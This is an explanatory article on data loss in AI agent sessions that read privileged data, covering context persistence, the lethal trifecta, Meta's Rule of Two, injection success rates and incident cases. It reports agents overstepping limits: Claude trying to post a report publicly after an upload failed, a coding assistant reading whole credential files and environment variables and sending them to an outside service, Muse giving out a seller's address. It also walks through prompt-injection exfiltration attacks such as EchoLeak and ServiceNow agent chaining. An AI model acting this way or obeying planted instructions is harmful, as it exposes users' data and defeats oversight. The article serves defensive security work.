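# Data loss from AI agent sessions that read privileged data: risk, monitoring and containment

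## Agents, sessions and privileged data

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. The software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. To do useful office work, an agent often has to read data that only some people are allowed to see, such as payroll records, customer files and passwords. Whatever the agent reads is added to the model's input, and any message, web request or file the agent writes afterwards can expose some of that data to someone who isn't authorized to see it.

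Security specialists call this outcome data loss. An outsider can cause it by planting instructions in something the agent will read. The agent can also disclose data by mistake, and its user can use the agent for purposes the employer never approved.

### The agent loop

The model in an agent never opens a file itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, the model only emits a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, and other software runs the operation. Such a request is a tool call. All the text that the model receives at a given step is its context: the developer's instructions, the conversation with the user, and the results of earlier tool calls. The loop then goes as follows:

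1. The software sends the context to the model, together with a description of the available tools.
2. The model returns either a final reply or a tool call.
3. If it is a tool call, the software runs it.
4. The software adds the call and its result to the end of the context.
5. The software sends the longer context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final reply.

The software may also refuse a tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) leaves that decision with the application, where a company can impose a rule without relying on the model's judgement. Tools that the model's provider runs on its own servers, most commonly web search, are an exception. Anthropic's servers can complete several searches before the customer's application receives any response, so the application usually learns of those calls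 afterwards.

Let *h*ₜ be the context after step *t*, *c*ₜ the tool call at that step and *r*ₜ its result. Then *h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *c*ₜ + *r*ₜ, where "+" means "followed by". This rule never removes anything. A document that the agent reads at step 3 is part of *h*₃, and *h*₃₀ begins with *h*₃, so the model's context at step 30 still contains the document word for word.

Commercial agents do work this way. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, builds each prompt so that the previous one is an exact prefix of it. The provider can reuse its earlier computation as long as the beginning of the prompt stays the same, which gives the engineers a reason to leave old material in place. Bolin adds that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single user message, and that when the user writes again, the whole history is sent with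 the new message.

The rule has exceptions when the context grows too long for the model. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that lets a developer have the oldest tool results replaced with a placeholder. By default, this clearing starts at 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and keeps the three most recent tool calls and their results. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) distinguishes clearing from compaction, which replaces the entire history with a summary, and from memory, which consists of notes that the agent writes to outside storage and can read in a later session. These measures matter at the scale of the paper's demonstration, in which the agent reads eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each. A request to look at a short spreadsheet and two emails will not trigger any of them.

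Developers built these features to save money and keep the model focused, and they do not reliably erase data. A summary can still contain an account balance. Clearing removes a tool result but by default leaves the arguments of every call, along with anything the model has already written about the document. If the agent has a memory tool, Anthropic's system warns the model before clearing so that the model can save important content. Codex's compaction adds an encrypted item to the shortened history. According to Bolin, this item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, and a customer's monitor cannot search it for account numbers. It is safest to assume that content from step 3 can still affect step 30, even when nobody can find it in the text.

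### Sessions, readers and outward calls

An agent session is one continuous run of an agent over a single accumulating context, from the first instruction to the close. Ordinary computer security ties a session to a login. In *SP 800-171r3*, a set of security requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a logical session begins when a user, or a process acting for a user, accesses a system. One agent session can involve several logical sessions, such as one on the mail server and one on the accounting system. Closing them all stops the agent from reading more, but what it has already read remains in its context.

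Privileged data are data that only a defined set of people or systems may read. They include passwords, access keys and other credentials, which deserve extra care because anyone who obtains one can use it to read more data. The people allowed to read privileged data need not be senior. For example, a list of customers' unpaid invoices is privileged if only two clerks may see it.

Let *S* be the people who may read a piece of data. An outward call is a tool call whose content or effects someone outside *S* can see, so whether a call is outward depends on the data as well as the tool. Let *R* be the people who can read whatever travels through a channel, such as the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat. Costa and colleagues let the data through only if everyone in *R* is also in *S*. Under this rule, an email to the same recipients may be allowed to carry one attachment but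 not another. Calls that seem only to read data can also be outward. For example, Costa and colleagues note that a public web search may have effects that outsiders can observe, such as in a website's visitor statistics.

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. It is possible because the model receives instructions and documents together as one long text. Developers mark each part of that text with its origin, and the model is supposed to give a user's request more weight than a sentence in a web page. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, reports in *Zero risk isn't the job* that these attacks succeed less often as models improve, though the rate is still above zero.

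### The ledger session

Suppose Ana wants to compare list prices with what customers have paid. Her finance assistant reads a public price list, then a confidential customer ledger that only Ana and her colleague Ben may read. Next it reads an email from a supplier. Ana then asks it to send the supplier a summary.

She means a summary of the price list, but her request does not say so. When the model drafts the email, its context holds the price list, the ledger and the supplier's message. (Context clearing at Anthropic's default settings would have changed nothing, because it keeps the last three tool calls.) The email is harmless if it draws only on the price list. But if it mentions what a named customer paid, the supplier has received ledger data. The same is true if it says that one buyer accounts for most of the demand, even though it quotes no line of the ledger.

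Data loss occurs when privileged data reach someone not entitled to them. NIST's glossary likewise defines *data loss* as exposure through theft or leakage, and does not include deletion.

Unauthorised access means that the agent reads data it should not. Ana is allowed to read the ledger, so an assistant acting with her rights can open it without a breach. If Carl from the sales department, who is not allowed to read the ledger, had started the session and a badly configured connection had opened it for him, the breach would have occurred at that moment, even if the data went no further.

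An agent has excessive access if it can read more than its task needs, for example if the assistant's account can also open the payroll. NIST's principle of least privilege would rule this out, since it allows users, and processes acting for them, only the access that their assigned tasks require. Excessive access can persist for years without incident, but it determines how much data could be lost if something goes wrong.

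In the ledger session, Ana had the right to read the ledger and a good reason to have the agent read it, but the data could still end up with the supplier. Costa and colleagues note that a model can misread the user's intention or make a needless tool call even when all its data come from trustworthy sources. The supplier's email, or a forgery of it, could also have contained a prompt injection aimed at the ledger. The loss would then be exfiltration, which is data loss that someone causes on purpose. The session has what a thief needs, namely privileged data, text from outside and a way to send data out. Clinton thinks the most likely threat for many organisations is a leak through personal agents that connect separate systems without enough oversight, and he lists prompt injection as a further concern. He gives no figures for that ranking, so it should be treated as a practitioner's judgement.

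### The exits

Ledger content could leave this session by several routes, of which the email to the supplier is the most obvious. The following table lists them.

| Exit | How ledger content gets into it | Who may then see it |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The assistant writes it into the text or attaches a file | Every recipient, including those in copy |
| Web address | The address that the assistant requests contains it | Whoever runs the website |
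| File in a shared folder | The assistant saves its working notes there | Everyone with access to the folder |
| Tool argument | The assistant passes it to an outside service, for example as a search term | The operator of that service |
| Reply on screen | The assistant includes it in its answer | The person at the keyboard, and anyone who later receives the conversation |
| Log | The software records the tool call or the prompt | Staff who read the logs |
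| Long-term memory | The assistant saves a note for later use | Whoever runs a later session that loads the note |

Emails and web requests are technically tool arguments too, but each has its own row because their readers differ. An email lists its recipients in the address line, whereas a web address gives little indication of who will see the request.

The reply on screen is harmless while Ana is at the keyboard. Costa and colleagues therefore treat replies to the user as inconsequential in their basic design, but propose an earlier check for settings where replies do matter, such as when Carl is asking. Logs can also expose data. Clinton explains that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can stream every tool call with its parameters to a company's security monitoring system, and that the stream includes the content of prompts by default. Most people who read that system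 will not be Ana or Ben. The table also omits the model's provider, which receives the entire context at every step unless the company runs the model on its own machines. Costa and colleagues assume that adversaries cannot observe this traffic, and a company that makes the same assumption is relying on its provider.

If the assistant hands part of the job to a second agent, the message between them is an eighth exit for data. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) includes such messages among its seven channels, along with final output, tool arguments, tool results, memory, logs and files. The study used 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, each with a store of sensitive fields and a list of the fields the task required. It counted a leak whenever a field outside that list appeared in a channel. Across 4,979 runs with five models, single agents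 leaked data in their final output in 43.2 per cent of runs. Groups of agents did so in 27.2 per cent of runs, but they leaked data in messages between agents in 68.8 per cent and in shared memory in 46.7 per cent.

When a worker agent receives a diagnosis it doesn't need, data minimisation has failed, but no outsider has seen the data. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish this internal exposure from transmission across a trust boundary and from actual harm, so 68.8 per cent is not a rate of data loss. They measured only final output, messages and memory at scale, so there are no comparable figures for tool arguments, logs and files. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones. The finding that checks on the final output miss many exposures should still hold for newer models. In 41.7 per cent of the multi-agent runs, the data appeared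 in messages or memory but not in the final output.

A company cannot identify every route by which data could leave an agent session just by considering what it expects the agent to do. Clinton recounts that Anthropic gave an incident-response agent permission to read production logs, use Slack and draft documents. In November 2025 the company moved the agent to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, before any human had joined the channel, the agent used Slack to ask a second agent for a code fix. This route had been open since the agent got access to Slack months earlier. The worst result Clinton's team could identify was a line from the logs appearing in a proposed code change, which a person would review anyway.

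Most companies already have access control, but it only decides who may read the ledger. Once it has correctly allowed the assistant to open the file on Ana's behalf, it doesn't control what happens to the content. NIST has a separate requirement, information flow enforcement, for regulating where information can travel. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, pointed out that in conventional software, neither access control nor encryption directly enforces rules about information flow. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could stop a computing service from passing on the data it needed to do its work. He observed that a service that computes wrongly leaves evidence in its results, while one that leaks data generally leaves no sign. If the assistant leaked the ledger's contents by email, Ana would find an ordinary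 message in her sent folder and an unchanged ledger.

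## Why reading privileged data raises the risk of a session

Until Ana's assistant opens the customer ledger, its emails cannot give away the ledger's contents. Once the ledger is in its context, any of them might. The argument for treating the session as riskier from then on has three premises:

1. What the agent reads stays in its context.
2. The model cannot reliably tell instructions from data.
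3. At least one later call is outward.

If all three premises are true, a single diverted or mistaken step is enough for data loss. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) makes a well-known version of this argument about theft. Accidental loss requires only the first and third premises.

### What the agent reads stays in context

In a long session, clearing or compaction may have removed the ledger from the context by the time the agent sends an email. But the model writes the summary that compaction leaves behind, and it is hard to predict what that summary will contain. Willison discusses an OpenAI report about a model in training that added unrequested instructions to itself while summarising its work. OpenAI observed this extremely rarely and saw no effect on the model's later behaviour. The case involved instructions rather than privileged data, so it is only a reason not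 to rely on summaries to remove such data.

Encrypted reasoning may also expose privileged data. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return some of a model's reasoning to customers in encrypted form so that the model can use it later. Willison describes research that recovered this reasoning in plain text. The providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers could not repeat the attack afterwards. A model that has reasoned about a ledger may well have repeated some of its figures, so it seems prudent to protect the encrypted reasoning as carefully as the ledger itself.

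Closing the session is a better way to address the risk. A new session with an empty context holds nothing from the ledger, so the risk attaches to the session rather than permanently to the agent. This only works if the new context is actually empty. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that a growing share of what agents read at the start of a session comes from earlier sessions, through memory, project files and shared workspaces.

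### The model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Developers mark each part of the context to show its origin, but these marks don't force the model to treat the text accordingly. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026, summarised by Willison) found that models infer a passage's origin largely from its style. When they reworded hostile passages to look less like the format the model expects, while keeping the meaning the same for a human reader, average attack success in their dataset fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

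Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, and they add filters, which are separate programs that scan incoming text or check the agent's actions. If these defences always worked, the way the model reads its context would hardly matter.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules). Most of these defences had originally been reported to hold attackers to near-zero success. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees how the defence responds and revises the next attempt. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, according to Willison (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition, in which the 500 participants between them defeated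 all 12 defences. Willison concludes that testing a defence with a fixed set of example attacks is almost useless.

Results since then are much better for some models. Much of the evidence comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that measures how often attackers succeed after one attempt and after several. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that model, which dates from late 2025. Anthropic gives the results for Opus 4.7, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The row for Opus 4.6 instead uses Anthropic's own tests of an agent that operates a computer through its screen, as reported by VentureBeat.

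| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38% and 99% |
| Opus 4.6, screen use without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.7, agent red teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | About 10% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
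| Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The last column shows the calculated chance of at least one success in *n* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The observed figures are lower in every row, probably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. Even so, on the test used for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attacker was roughly ten times as likely to succeed at least once in 15 attempts as in a single attempt.

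Because the tests differ in difficulty, only those two models can be compared directly, and the improvement between them is real. It doesn't extend to every supplier. Within 15 attempts on the same test, attackers succeeded in 16.5 per cent of cases against Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and in 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Results also depend on the setting. Opus 4.6, which did so badly at screen use, withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. VentureBeat reports that added safeguards cut the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.8 as a browser agent from 31.5 to 0.5 per cent.

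The best evidence that defences now suffice comes from tests of Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar result for its coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's tool calls so that the user does not have to approve each one. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 or two other recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex.

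If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the ten runs of a scenario nearly always turn out alike, there are in effect only 72 observations, and the limit rises to about 4 per cent. A more serious weakness is that the attacks were optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic discloses this and presents it as a test with unseen attacks, which is fair, but it means that nobody was adapting the attacks to the models under test, which is how the defences of 2025 were broken.

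Large numbers of attacks can also mislead. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a larger set of successful attacks may be the same attack repeated many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in three or four runs out of five, although Willison accepts that this was not strictly prompt injection, since the model followed no planted instruction.

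Willison takes the progress seriously, citing a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 all failed. He still would not deploy a system in which one successful injection could cause irreversible damage. When an Anthropic employee suggested that the company should have announced that auto mode had defeated the lethal trifecta, Willison replied that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation.

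His caution seems right for privileged data. Theft by injection has become difficult on the best-defended models, and that may be enough protection for data of modest value. It is not enough for payroll records and passwords, because an outsider who can email the assistant can keep trying with very little effort. An injection filter also has no reason to catch a harmful request that comes from the legitimate user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code such a request, and the agent sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs.

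### Someone outside can see a later call

Willison calls the ways a tool could send data out "almost limitless". Even an image loaded from a website or a link the user clicks can send it.

An agent can be built without any of these. If it makes no outward calls after reading the ledger, its calls cannot leak the ledger, however badly the model behaves. The third premise is therefore the easiest for a company to make false by design. OpenAI did something similar with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound requests but does not try to keep injections out of the material the model reads. Willison prefers this approach because it is deterministic and so doesn't depend on a model's judgement, and because removing some outward connections usually reduces usefulness less than removing access to the data.

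But companies often want an office agent because it can send things. Ana's assistant would be little use to her if it couldn't write to suppliers. If some outward calls have to remain, the company needs to know about all of them. In some real cases, data left through a destination that the designers had approved.

### One step is enough

Under these premises, a loss is possible in one step but not necessarily likely, and a company could reasonably accept a small enough chance of it. The company should still tolerate less risk than it would for most computer errors, because a disclosure can't be undone. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, gives the example of a developer's backups, which can restore a damaged file but can't reverse the exposure of a key.

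A session can also put data at risk without an attacker. In one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. The user had wanted the report stored, and Claude was looking for another way to store it.

This near miss shows that an agent can come close to losing data without taking in any untrusted content. The agent needed only a report, a public website and a failed upload. Clinton's rule of thumb, which he uses in his review process, is that an agent that takes in no untrusted content has an agent-specific risk close to zero, and he advises companies to move quickly in such cases. That estimate is sensible for prompt injection but too low for data loss as a whole.

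### Loaded data and accessible data

Suppose Ana's assistant runs two sessions on the same morning, both with permission to open the ledger. In the first, it has opened the ledger to compare prices, so the data are loaded. In the second, Ana only wants to know when a delivery will arrive, so the assistant doesn't open the ledger and the data are merely accessible.

The supplier's email arrives in both sessions with a planted instruction to send customer prices to an outside address, and the model follows it. In the delivery session, the agent opens the ledger and then sends the prices, while the agent in the price session has already loaded the ledger and sends them directly. The outsider gets the prices either way, so standing access carries a risk of theft even if the agent never uses it for its proper task. A company that watched only sessions with loaded data would not start watching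 the delivery session until the agent had opened the ledger.

Loading privileged data adds three things to that risk, one of which is accidental disclosure. In the delivery session, a clumsy reply to the supplier cannot reveal a customer's price unless the agent has first opened the ledger, which it has no good reason to do. In the price session, the model already has the prices, so a badly worded reply is enough to disclose one.

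Loading privileged data also creates copies of it at the model's provider and sometimes in logs, and people can misuse those copies even if the agent makes no outward call. Researchers led by HD Moore of the security firm Dragos tested this by sending AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake credentials, each traceable to its prompt. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that fake credentials were later used and that data from at least three providers was exposed. Thieves took a couple of hundred fake cloud-computing keys and tried some within hours. Some of the prompts had passed through resellers in a marketplace for AI services, so the risk may be much lower for a company that contracts directly with one large provider. The experiment gives no rate for that case.

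Finally, if a session has already read privileged data, an attacker can steal that data without causing another read. In the delivery session, a monitor might detect that an assistant handling a question about a delivery has just opened the customer ledger. The price session gives a monitor no suspicious read to detect, because the assistant made only the read Ana wanted. How much this matters depends on whether anyone is monitoring the session and how odd the extra read would look. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into exfiltrating data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

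The injection success rates quoted above do not separate sessions that have loaded privileged data from those that can only access it, so they don't measure how much loading the data adds to the risk. Loading probably adds little when an attacker faces no monitoring, but it accounts for nearly all the risk of accidental loss.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's lethal trifecta is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into sending out private data. Willison mainly warned people who connect tools from different makers, because each tool may look harmless and no single maker sees the combination. A single tool can also provide all three. A connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service, could read messages from strangers, open private projects and publish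 proposed changes. Willison advised users to avoid the combination entirely.

The trifecta concerns what a session has access to, so it applies equally to Ana's delivery session and her price session. It also covers only theft. A session without untrusted content doesn't meet the trifecta, but the agent can still email the ledger to the wrong person by mistake.

In October 2025 Meta turned the idea into a design rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection:

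- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a booking or a file. If a task needs all three properties and cannot continue in a fresh session, the agent should not work autonomously. Meta requires supervision through a person's approval or another reliable check.

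Meta's main example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message contains a planted instruction to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because the bot reads mail from strangers (A), can see the private inbox (B) and can send messages (C). Meta describes three ways to stop it, each of which removes or restricts one property:

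- Without A, the bot processes mail only from trustworthy senders, so the spam never enters its context.
- Without B, it has no access to sensitive data or systems, for instance because it runs in a test environment.
- With C restricted, it can send new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

In an inbox, private data and untrusted input are hard to separate, because the same message can be both private and written by a stranger. Filtering by sender helps, but a trusted friend may forward a hostile message or lose control of an account. A test environment would make the bot safe, but it couldn't answer real mail there. It is usually more practical to restrict what an assistant like this can send. The same applies to Ana's assistant. She needs the ledger and has to read what suppliers write, so somebody should check the outgoing email.

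### Whether the order of reading matters

Meta describes the attack as a chain from A to B to C, which might suggest that the untrusted text has to come first. In Ana's price session it came second, and the danger was the same. Let *a* be the step at which untrusted text enters the context and *b* the step at which the ledger enters it. A planted instruction can influence only calls after *a*, and only calls after *b* can carry ledger data. A theft is therefore possible at any outward step *t* for which

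*t* > max(*a*, *b*).

Swapping *a* and *b* does not change this condition. If the untrusted text comes first, it is still in the context when the agent reads the ledger, and the planted instruction may even have caused the agent to open the ledger. One order might give the attacker better odds, since a model may react differently to early and late text, but the formula does not capture any such difference.

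The risk from an outward call depends heavily on when the assistant makes it. If the assistant had emailed its summary of the price list before opening the ledger, the email could not have contained ledger data. If it had sent the email after opening the ledger but before reading the supplier's message, no instruction in that message could have steered the model, though the model could still have included ledger data by mistake.

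Meta allows for this with a one-way switch. An agent may start with A and C, browse the internet, and then gain B within the same session, provided that the developer disables communication when the agent turns to internal systems. The agent then has A and B, because the web pages it has read are still in its context. If the developer later restored communication, the agent would have all three properties. The switch can go only one way because disabling a tool does not undo what the session has already read, such as the ledger or a web page. Restoring C safely requires either a new session that inherits neither the data nor the untrusted text, or a check on outgoing data.

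### Limits and critics of the rule

Willison welcomed the Rule of Two as the best practical advice available while prompt injection remains unsolved. He conceded that his trifecta covers only exfiltration. An injected agent can also do harm without stealing anything, and he thought the Rule of Two solved that problem neatly by including changes of state.

Willison soon added a reservation about Meta's original diagram, which marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state as safe. He objected that this pair can do damage even when no private data are involved, and noted that an exception for it would spoil the simplicity of the rule. One of the post's authors accepted the criticism of the label in a public discussion, and Meta changed the wording to "lower risk". The author explained that B covers any sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without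 B can change only things that don't matter for its user's security. He described the rule as a minimum bar against the worst results of injection, not as sufficient security.

That answer is consistent, but it depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive". Someone has to decide that in advance for each system, and a shared folder that looks unimportant may turn out to supply input to another agent. A security researcher's annotated copy of the post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), raises the related question of whether changing state, under C, includes changing the agent's own internal state. If it does, almost any agent with a memory has C. If it doesn't, an agent with A and B could save ledger data or a planted instruction in a note, and a later session with C could load it.

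Another complaint is that the most useful agents need all three properties. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It also acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. In its post, Meta describes the rule as a supplement to ordinary principles such as least privilege, and lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems it does not solve.

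For data loss, the most important of these limits is that the rule doesn't cover mistakes. An agent with B and C can read the whole ledger and write to anyone, and it complies with the rule as long as it never reads anything from a stranger. It can still make every accidental disclosure described above. The rule is sound advice about injection, but a company that adopts it still needs a way to check what a session sends out after reading privileged data.

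### Forty outward calls

A small chance of disclosure per call can add up over a long session. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from measurements. Suppose that an agent has loaded the ledger, and that each later outward call has a 0.1 per cent chance of disclosing some of it to the wrong person. If the calls are independent, the chance of at least one disclosure in 40 calls is

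1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9 per cent.

Only calls made after the agent loads privileged data add to the risk. If the agent makes 30 of its 40 calls before it opens the ledger, the chance falls to about 1.0 per cent, so a company can reduce the risk by having the agent read privileged data as late as the task allows.

However, the calls are probably not independent, because they all draw on the same context. If the model has misunderstood who may see customers' prices, it will probably repeat the error in the next email, and a planted instruction that has worked once is still in the context at the next step. But a model that has correctly understood a clear request may handle all 40 calls well. The observed rates for repeated injection attempts also suggest dependence, since they were lower than independence would predict.

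Suppose instead that 1 session in 100 has gone wrong in some such way, with a 10 per cent chance of disclosure per call, and that the other 99 carry no risk. The average per call is still 0.1 per cent. But the chance that a randomly chosen session contains a disclosure is now only about 1.0 per cent:

0.01 × (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) ≈ 0.0099.

Both versions average 40 disclosing calls over 1,000 sessions. When calls are independent, the disclosures occur in about 39 sessions, nearly always one in each. In the other version, they occur in about ten sessions, roughly four in each. A company that finds one leaked price should therefore check the other messages from the same session first.

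## How data has left agent sessions

Ana's ledger session is invented, but commercial agents have failed in similar ways. In most known thefts using planted instructions, security researchers attacked a product as a test and reported their findings to its maker. Most actual losses have been accidents. Misuse by an agent's own user rarely becomes public, and the most detailed account of it comes from simulations.

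### Planted instructions

To answer an employee's questions, Microsoft 365 Copilot can read everything that the employee can, including emails and internal files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending the employee an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which has the same name. When the employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the outsider's email along with other material. An instruction planted in the email caused Copilot to put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically requested that address through a Microsoft service that the product's security rules allowed, and the details reached the outsider.

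Aim Security did this only in tests, and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Microsoft fixed the service in May 2025, a month before the flaw became public, and customers did not have to act. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused data exfiltration from an AI system in commercial use, but the only known exfiltration was in Aim Security's tests. Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores rate how serious the flaw is and do not measure how much anyone lost.

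EchoLeak also shows that displaying a reply can leak data even when only an entitled user can see it. The employee was entitled to everything in Copilot's answer, but displaying the answer triggered a web request that an outsider could see. A designer can treat replies as safe only if the software that displays them fetches nothing from the web.

In a related demonstration called ShadowLeak, researchers attacked ChatGPT's Deep Research feature while it had access to a Gmail inbox. An email again triggered the leak, and inbox data left in a web request. This time the request came from the service's own servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' computers might not have detected it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

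ServiceNow's software handles support tickets and other company records, and its Now Assist agents can pass work to one another. The Hacker News (2025) reported a test in which Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni used this feature to get at another user's ticket, which his account had no right to read. The account could write tickets, so he filed one containing a planted instruction. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise that ticket, the agent called on a second agent, which could read and change records, and the protected ticket's contents ended up in Costello's ticket. Both agents had the administrator's rights, because Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of whoever starts the interaction. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

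The tickets were part of the test, so no customer lost data. ServiceNow replied that the agents were working as intended. It clarified its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but the feature was still on by default in early 2026, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. Costello recommends that a person approve powerful actions and that companies keep harmless and powerful agents in separate teams. Customers can already change these settings, but Costello found that the software often groups agents together without users realising it, so in practice they are left with the default.

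In this test the data stayed inside ServiceNow, but copying it was still an outward call because the attacker could read the ticket that received it. A company that inspected only its outgoing emails and web requests would have missed the copying.

In January 2026, a similar problem came to light in Claude Cowork, which Anthropic had just released. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) describes a vulnerability rather than a known theft. Cowork could read files on the user's computer, and a malicious document could make it send them through Anthropic's own file service to an account outside the user's control. The user did not have to approve the transfer. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files.

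In both EchoLeak and the Cowork case, the data left through a service belonging to the product's maker. Companies can't easily block such services, because the product needs some of them to work. A rule that allows all traffic to Anthropic allows it whether the account belongs to the employer or to an attacker.

The case closest to a real theft involves OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that users can extend with add-ons written by strangers. Cisco tested the top-ranked add-on in OpenClaw's public collection and found that it silently sent data to an attacker's server and used prompt injection to get around the agent's safety rules. According to the TechRadar opinion piece *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily*, users had downloaded the add-on thousands of times. Some of them probably lost data, but the download count does not show how many or what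 they lost. The add-on also contained its own commands, so it worked partly as ordinary malware that did not need to trick the model.

In *Inside the lethal trifecta* (2026), Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos similarly calls the threat "still mostly theory", because the best-known examples are research demonstrations. Those demonstrations do show that the route existed in products companies were using. The lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, since a successful theft may leave only an authorised call in the log. In EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

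### Accidents

A coding assistant caused the best-documented accidental exposure of credentials. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that the security firm NordLayer discovered the case with its own monitoring product. A quality assurance engineer asked the assistant to review proposed software changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to an access token in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service, presumably the one running the model. It did this in ten sessions over three weeks.

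In one case the assistant was working on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. The assistant then read all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs can look up), which exposed more passwords. Its output eventually included a warning that secrets had leaked into the session and a recommendation to replace them. TechRadar doesn't mention any misuse of the passwords or any repair by the company. The account comes only from NordLayer, which sells the product that found the problem, but nothing in it is technically surprising.

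Closing each session did not help. Every new session began without the passwords, but the project's instructions sent the assistant back to the same file. The file also gave the assistant the keys to several other systems, when it needed only one token.

Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, describes an accident in October 2026 in which Meta's Muse agent gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer. The agent had the address and was arranging a pickup, and the seller knew about neither the arrangement nor the disclosure. The loss cannot be reversed, because the buyer has seen the address. The fault was that the seller had not decided to share it, and a filter that checked only the message's content might have missed this because sellers often tell buyers where they live.

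A month later, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported on internal posts by Meta employees who were concerned that Muse could be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. The posts do not establish that this happened. If it did, one user's data entered another user's session, which is a different fault from a badly chosen message.

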